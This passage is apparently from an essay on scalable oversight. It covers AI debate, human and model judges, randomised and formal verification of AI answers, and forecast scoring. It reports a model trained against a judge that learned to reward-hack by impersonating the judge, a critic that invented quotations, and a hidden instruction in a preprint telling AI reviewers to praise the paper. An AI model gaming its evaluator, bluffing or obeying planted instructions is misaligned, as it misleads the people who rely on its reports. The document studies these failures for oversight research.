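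*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A prover breaks its claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to challenge these probabilities as too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9999% chance of containing no divisor. Across a million ranges, those probabilities imply about one false claim, which is enough to invalidate the argument. If the prover can't locate the false range, it can't reliably show that any particular estimate is off, so the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw either.

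The protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not overturn the conclusion. The primality argument that checks a million ranges fails this condition even when the number is prime. If the estimator lowers each probability from 100% to 99.9999% and treats the ranges as independent, the chance that all million claims are true falls to about 37%. An honest prover would need a more stable argument, and some true claims may not have one. A long proof in which every step is essential has the same problem.

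### Experiments up to 2024

OpenAI first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters each claimed a different digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, so the experiment tested selective evidence rather than false evidence.

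In a later experiment using language, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate helped both human and model judges, and the humans were more accurate than the models. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the story too. Much of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding useful passages. A judge who hasn't read a story is also a poor stand-in for someone who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

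Kenton and others tested that harder situation in 2024 by having weak models judge strong ones on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat in many of these studies. Researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, even if the consultant knew the right answer every time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it chose, which makes the comparison fairer.

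### People as judges

People still judge debates only slightly better than chance in some recent tests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, each with one true and one false statement. One pair was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, which was true, or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

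The 507 participants were not experts. Each chose a statement, read a debate or a consultancy and chose again. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic. They split the participants among five conditions:

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
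| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the final figure is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% around the final figure. If the debate had only made people abandon their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine percentage points. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The difference between the two groups' final scores is small enough to be due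 to chance.

A verdict this unreliable is weak evidence. If judges are right 57.6% of the time whichever side is correct, someone who is 70% confident in an answer should become 76% confident after a verdict in its favour.

Confident verdicts were more accurate than average. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and discussion groups and kept only judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of the judgments remained. Combining individual verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote gave 65.3% accuracy. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

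Human judges are also vulnerable to rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. These devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped whether that side was right or wrong. No single device had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so typical rhetoric may have a different effect, but a model trained to win debates would similarly select rhetoric that changes verdicts.

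The judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may have little to do with speaking order, because the study used only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The gap could also appear if the first two stories were easier. The average of roughly 52% also reflects a deliberately hard choice, because the rival suspect was the innocent character whom earlier readers had suspected most.

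People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but the people who mentioned it may already have been better judges.

### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debate to models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the results for six judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

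| Judge | Correct before | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, fell from fairly good accuracy to roughly chance. Most of the judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate could improve few of their answers but could make many worse.

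Discussion among copies of one model did not help much either. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time if it had been right, and to the right answer 18% of the time if it had been wrong. In panels of different models with different personas, judges in the minority were more likely to switch if they had been wrong.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when debate helps a model judge. In their version of debate, a proposer writes an answer and a critic running on the same model decides whether to agree with it. A weaker judge reads both and accepts or rejects the answer. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. The judge could see the whole problem.

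They scored judges with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for correct answers and another for incorrect answers, then averages the two. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
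| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. For example, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when a critic was added. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more careful judge, because each pair had either both or neither.

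The gains came mostly from fewer missed errors. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false alarms hardly changed. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the verdict stayed the same in 94–99% of cases. In theory, extra rounds help by narrowing a dispute that is too large for the judge. The result is consistent with this, because a judge who can run a program on the critic's counterexample doesn't need the dispute narrowed.

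### Training models to win debates

A check that works on ordinary answers may fail once a developer trains a model to pass it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge read only the solution in the baseline, while in debate it also read critiques written by the model being trained. It judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of times the judge accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was one minus that share. Neither method used the answer key for training. The researchers used it to measure the results and, for comparison, to train the model separately with rewards based on the key.

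Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
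| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy differs by only two points. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop.

Debate needed a word limit to work. In early runs without one, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed even within the limit. Giving the solver a second turn partly made up for the judge's weakness. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward depended only on getting solutions rejected.

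Even occasional mistakes by the judge could do lasting damage. Lechner and colleagues proved that in some learning problems, a learner can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. When a learner instead sees correct labels with k errors among them, it makes closer to k extra mistakes. The result concerns the worst case, so typical training may go better.

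A judge's mistakes are worse when they follow a pattern than when they are random, because a debater can learn to trigger them. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and others that shows how such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests juries of varied judges as a defence. In Carro and colleagues' tests, however, going from three to seven model judges brought no reliable gain.

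### When both debaters believe the same falsehood

Debate can expose a false claim only if one of the debaters disputes it. Suppose invoice 8 is hard to read, and both models misread the 50 as 100. Model A claims a total of 980 dollars, and model B doesn't object. If the rules force B to dispute something, it has no reason to pick the half that contains the error. It will probably lead the judge to an invoice that A has read correctly, and the judge will rule for A.

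The risk is high when both debaters are copies of one model, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, especially on the puzzles. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, so the judge probably missed many of the same errors.

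Assigning opposite sides guarantees that one model argues for the truth, but that model may lack the facts to prove it. It may also accept a false premise that its opponent relies on, so the judge hears no objection. A judge with independent knowledge could still notice the error, but this safeguard is unreliable when the system has more knowledge than the judge.

To estimate roughly how much shared errors matter, suppose a system is right 70% of the time and the critic shares its false belief in 60% of the cases it gets wrong, which is about how often leading models acting as judges repeated one another's mistakes. Even if the judge accepts every correct answer and catches every error the critic disputes, 18% of all answers will be wrong and still pass, so only about 80% of accepted answers will be correct. A critic with different knowledge could raise that figure, but more rounds of argument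 would not.

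## Breaking an answer into claims that can be verified

People can verify some answers without a debate, even when the system that produced them is far better at the task than they are. In the debate about the 600-digit number, for example, neither model could find the two prime factors, but anyone given the factors could check them by multiplying them on a laptop in an instant. Verifying a solution can be much easier than finding it, because finding it can require searching through a vast number of possibilities.

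Verifying an answer isn't always easier than finding one. A delivery company can quickly confirm that a proposed route visits all 200 customers and is 900 kilometres long. Confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every map.

### Random tests of a matrix product

Freivalds' test, the randomised check of a matrix product, shows how a verifier can do far less work than the system and still catch almost every error. Suppose a system multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). It gives the product C as (4, 6) and (10, 13), but the last entry should be 12. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. There are four possible columns:

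| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

Half the columns expose the error. For larger matrices, the share is never less than half. Let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

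s + d·rⱼ

where s is the contribution of the other entries in that row. Since d isn't zero, the sum can be zero for only one of the two possible values of rⱼ. The verifier picks that value half the time, so each random column misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. The chance that 20 independent columns all miss it is at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. A correct product always passes, provided that the arithmetic is exact.

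Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications. Each round of the test takes at most three times 10,000², or 300 million, so 20 rounds take at most 6 billion. Faster multiplication methods exist, but the time every known one takes for n-by-n matrices grows faster than n². Recomputing a few randomly chosen entries would take even less computation than the test, but if only one of the 100 million entries is wrong, each entry checked has a one in 100 million chance of being the wrong one.

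The guarantee depends on the verifier's random choices, so it covers every wrong product, including one that a superhuman system designed to deceive the verifier, as long as the system can't predict the columns. If the verifier used the same 20 columns every time, the system could learn to produce wrong products that pass all 20 checks.

### Certificates and program checking

A certificate is extra material supplied with an answer that makes the answer easy to verify. The factors of a number certify that it isn't prime, and a completed sudoku certifies that the puzzle has a solution. The verifier doesn't need to know how the system found the answer or how reliable it usually is. If only one wrong answer in a million passes the check, an answer that passes is almost certainly correct even when the system is right only 30% of the time. The drawback is false alarms, since a verifier who requires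 a certificate rejects every correct answer that comes without one.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended this idea in 1989 to programs that supply no certificate. Their program checker takes a program, an input and the program's answer, and it may run the program on other inputs it chooses. With high probability, the checker must accept if the program is right on all inputs and reject if the answer to this input is wrong. If the answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may do either. Not counting its calls to the program, the checker must also run faster than known ways of solving the problem, so it can't just be a second solver with the same faults.

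One of their examples concerns two networks that may be identical except for the names of their points. If the program answers that they are identical, the checker can call it again to work out which point corresponds to which, and then compare the connections. If the program answers that they differ, the checker picks one of the two networks by a coin flip, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result is identical to the first network. If the networks do differ, a correct program's answer always matches the coin flip. But if they are identical, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network was picked, so the program's answer matches only half the time. The chance that a false "they differ" passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

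This is a consistency check, and unlike the checks on forecasts and chess positions, it has a known detection rate. It works because the problem has a precise structure that the checker can exploit. Nobody has found anything similar for a question such as whether a new drug will be safe.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Written proofs like those in First Proof are hard to verify without expert review, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). A formal proof takes much less expert time to verify because a computer checks the steps.

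Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Its proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions or earlier results according to fixed rules. Users still have to confirm that the author hasn't added axioms or used the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. They also rely on the checker having no bugs, but its core is small and people can test it separately. Beyond that, they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

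Writing the formal version takes work. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction between them never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The checker would accept a proof that n − 5 is never negative for every natural number n, although most readers would consider the statement false for n = 3.

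Such mismatches have appeared even in small, well-studied problems. On a Lean community forum (2022), Albert Jiang counted about 40 fixes to formal statements in miniF2F, a set of formalised mathematics problems used to test AI systems. Eighteen months later, Huajian Xin told the Lean community (2024) about another error, in a premise that should have been that 3n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Swapping the 2 and the 11 would require a remainder of 11 after division by 2. No number meets that condition, so a proof checker would accept any conclusion from it.

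A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that others can recheck. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can concentrate on the formal statements.

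A later case shows how much work this can save. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. A committee of five external physicists compared the formal version, about a million lines of code, with the original problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on 10 November, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Their approval is good evidence if they read the statement and definitions correctly. Outsiders can check whether they did, because the committee published the code.

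### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

A paper usually contains more than its main theorem, and a formal proof of the theorem may not cover the rest. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this true claim, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The formal proof passed even though the argument it was supposed to translate was wrong.

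Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen. A model drafts a formal version of the written proof, runs the proof checker and revises the draft until it passes. Nothing in this loop tests whether the draft still follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the draft can pass only if the model finds a different one.

They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI had announced on 8 September. The proof concerns whether a smooth flow can develop infinite values in finite time, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. If ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes, the two versions are:

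- In the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.
- In the Lean code, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

Here C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F. Someone who reused the paper's stronger bound would be relying on a claim that the cited code doesn't prove. The paper and the code also bound the effect of pressure differently, using different arguments to reach different inequalities.

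These differences don't show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether it is correct. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs. The Lean code could therefore establish the theorem while the written proof still needs a referee.

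GPT-6 Astra found each difference in about three minutes, but the researchers had already told it which lemma or bound they doubted. Comparing a whole paper with its formal version would be a larger task. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. That result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so ordinary papers may be much easier to disambiguate.

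### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a catalogue of part of the release).

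OpenAI made the first corrections within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

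The three withdrawals are the clearest refutations. By the end of November, mathematicians had also found errors that invalidated the conclusions of some other manuscripts, which OpenAI then corrected. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but also expected errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs without Lean verification. A small number of known errors so soon after publication could just mean that few people had read the manuscripts closely.

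Reading the manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his area of number theory. He found seven relevant, and one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae.

The results with formal proofs are easier to check, since anyone can rerun the proof checker and compare the formal statement with the original problem. One of them is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was fairly confident that the proof was valid because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had long worked on the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. When she asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it had to combine claims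 from all over the paper to answer.

For the manuscripts without a formal proof, readers need to know how often written proofs turn out to be wrong. OpenAI could estimate this from its attempts at formalisation if it recorded how many written proofs failed. The estimate might be too low, because the proofs that nobody has formalised yet may be harder or less reliable. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that in October AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, recommended that AI companies attach Lean proofs to their results and explain how they select problems.

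### Research answers in prose

Most research answers can't be formalised, but a verifier can split them into parts that need different checks. Suppose a system advises a city to replace 40 diesel buses with electric ones because this would save €500,000 a year.

| Part | Claim | Check | Error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The operator's report gives energy costs of €0.60 per km for diesel buses and €0.35 for electric ones | Find the figures in the report | The report is wrong or out of date |
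| Calculation | 40 buses × 50,000 km × €0.25 = €500,000 | Repeat the calculation | The formula leaves out a cost |
| Code | A simulation finds that electric buses can cover every route | Run it on routes with known results | The program fails in conditions that nobody tested |
| Inference | The city should therefore replace the buses | Look for reasons why the conclusion might not follow | An important consideration that the verifier also overlooks |

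The easiest check on a source is whether it exists. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit by Maxim Topaz and others, which found that in the first seven weeks of 2026, about one in 277 papers indexed in the medical database PubMed cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A search can expose an invented title, but someone has to read a real paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

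Giving that reading to a language model creates another weakness, because a source can influence the model that is checking it. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research papers, found a preprint in which a figure contained an instruction for AI reviewers to give the paper a good review. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a human reader would probably have missed it.

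Calculations are easier to verify, sometimes by a random test like Freivalds' algorithm. At x = 2, the polynomial in ChatGPT's Lean exercise equals 3, while the faulty factorisation gives 9. Two different cubic polynomials agree at three points at most, so testing a random number from a large range will almost always expose a false identity.

Inferences are the hardest part to verify. The verifier can't look up or compute whether a saving on energy justifies buying the buses, and so needs some of the knowledge required to answer the original, difficult question.

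### How small risks accumulate

Splitting a long answer makes each part easier to judge, but it also gives the verifier many chances to miss an error. Suppose 1% of the steps in an answer are wrong and the verifier catches 90% of the wrong ones. Then 0.1% of all steps are wrong but accepted. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one accepted error in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

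The table gives the same calculation for other risks and lengths.

| Risk of an accepted error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the overall risk for 1,000 steps below 5%, the risk per step has to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. A second verifier who also catches 90% of wrong steps would reduce the risk per step from 0.1% to 0.01%, but only if the two verifiers miss different errors.

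Errors may also cluster, for instance where a verifier doesn't know the subject well. The expected number of accepted errors is still one per 1,000 steps, but more answers have none and the others have several.

How much damage an error does depends on how the claims in an answer fit together. One false step breaks a proof that needs every step, but if an answer gives five separate reasons for the same conclusion, the conclusion can still be supported when one of them is wrong. The sign error in OpenAI's release spread to two other manuscripts because they used the same construction.

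Random samples of steps tend to miss rare errors, just as random tests miss rare contradictions. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a verifier who examines 100 of them has a 10% chance of finding it. A proof checker examines every step and almost never misses an error, so even a million lines of Lean code can be trustworthy.

### When every part is true

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true, because it may omit evidence. The bus calculation could be right in every detail but leave out the price of replacement batteries. A summary of the evidence on a drug might accurately describe three trials in which patients improved and omit five in which they didn't. Reading the three trials more carefully wouldn't reveal the other five, so the verifier would have to search for them, perhaps by comparing the summary with a public register of trials. Without such a register, it is hard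 to confirm that nothing is missing.

Formal proofs don't prevent omissions either. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is new. After OpenAI published its ten results in August, experts found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, Scientific American reports. This contradicted OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

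A conclusion can also be false because a word means one thing in the parts and another in the whole. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but he meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Someone checking the parts would have found ten problems marked open and solutions to them, and could still have accepted the false conclusion.

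Correct figures can support a wrong comparison as well:

| | Hospital A: deaths | Hospital B: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 29 of 900 (3.2%) | 6 of 100 (6.0%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 14 of 900 (1.6%) |
| All patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

An answer that gives only the last row and concludes that hospital B is safer is misleading, even though its numbers are correct. Hospital A has the lower death rate for both severe and mild cases, but it treats far more severe ones.

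Some judgments can't be divided into separate claims. The chess engine Leela's rating of 0.4 for a position comes from a neural network and a search, and a grandmaster can't verify it by approving a list of smaller facts. Judgments about whether a theorem matters or a translation preserves a poem's tone can't be verified this way either. An evaluator can list criteria for a good translation, such as grammar, completeness and correct names, but a system could meet all of them and still produce a bad poem.

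### Accuracy from ruled-out options

Experts can sometimes divide a question by subject instead of dividing the answer. For example, a cardiologist can rule out heart disease without making a diagnosis. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama explain how to estimate a system's accuracy from such exclusions. They use multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different expert's field. For each question, they pick one option at random and ask the expert in that field whether it is correct. The expert either confirms it as the answer or rules it out.

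The estimate uses the questions on which an expert ruled out an option. If the experts are reliable, a correct answer never matches the excluded option. With K options, a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If m is the share of the system's answers that match the excluded option, then

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) · m

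With four options and a match rate of 8%, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%. The estimate isn't affected if the system tends to pick one particular wrong option on each question, because the expert is chosen at random, independently of that tendency.

An exclusion, which rules out one option, gives less information than a known correct answer. If an AI system's accuracy is 76%, estimating it from 1,000 exclusions gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 1,000 known correct answers. Matching that precision would take about 3,600 exclusions. Asking one randomly chosen expert about each of 1,000 four-option questions would produce about 250 known correct answers and 750 exclusions. Combining the two resulting estimates, weighted by their precision, gives a margin of about 4 points.

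When applied to individual answers, an exclusion never rejects a correct answer and rejects one third of the wrong ones, which amount to 8% of all answers. About 83% of the remaining 92% are correct, so an answer that passes deserves only slightly more confidence than it did before the check.

The estimate is biased if the excluded options aren't chosen uniformly at random from the wrong ones. If experts choose which option to exclude and prefer obviously absurd ones that the system never picks, the match rate will be close to zero and the estimated accuracy close to 100%, however often the system is wrong. If the experts instead tend to exclude the most tempting wrong option, the estimate will be too low. For example, if the system is right 76% of the time, all its errors are on that option, and the experts exclude it 60% of the time, the estimated accuracy will be only 57%.

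Experts' mistakes also bias the estimate, even when the option they are asked about is chosen at random. If they wrongly rule out the correct answer in 5% of the cases where they are asked about it, the estimate falls from 76% to about 73%. If they instead share the system's errors, the estimate rises. For example, if they accept a third of the system's wrong answers that they are asked about, those questions are not counted among the exclusions, and the estimate rises to about 84%.

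## Waiting for outcomes that settle the answer

People can check an election forecast only after the votes are counted, but they can do so even if they know far less about politics than the forecaster. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster records a probability with a date, and someone defines what will count as a yes. Afterwards, a scorer compares the outcome with the forecast.

Deciding what will count as a yes takes the most care. For example, one question in a Metaculus tournament was whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement (an S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before 15 March 2026. The question specifies a document, an agency and a date, so there is little to argue about afterwards. If the question had been whether OpenAI would "move towards" a stock market listing by spring, a forecaster could have defended almost any answer.

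### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if p equals q. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Some other scores that seem reasonable don't have this property. The table compares the Brier score with the plain distance between forecast and outcome, for a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance.

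| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Lower is better in both columns. Training a model to minimise the distance would teach it to assign a probability of 100% to any event it estimated to be more likely than not.

A single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability for an event. Judging that takes many forecasts, and their average score also depends on the questions. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, someone who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events.

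Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, deal with this by comparing each model with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of yes. They also split the score into three parts, using a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is highest when half the events happen. Suppose a forecaster says 20% for half the questions and 80% for the rest, and the events in each group happen as often as forecast. Reliability is then 0, resolution 0.09 and uncertainty 0.25, which gives a score of 0.16. Someone who always said 50% on these questions would also have a reliability of 0,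 but their resolution would be 0 too, so they would score 0.25.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

To compare two forecasters, a scorer gives both the same questions and takes the difference between their squared errors on each one. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, the number of questions needed to detect an average improvement of δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and an improvement of 0.01, n is about 780. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 would take about 200 questions, and detecting one of 0.005 would take more than 3,000.

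The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about the same election may provide little more evidence than one, because a single surprise can decide them all.

### AI forecasters in 2026

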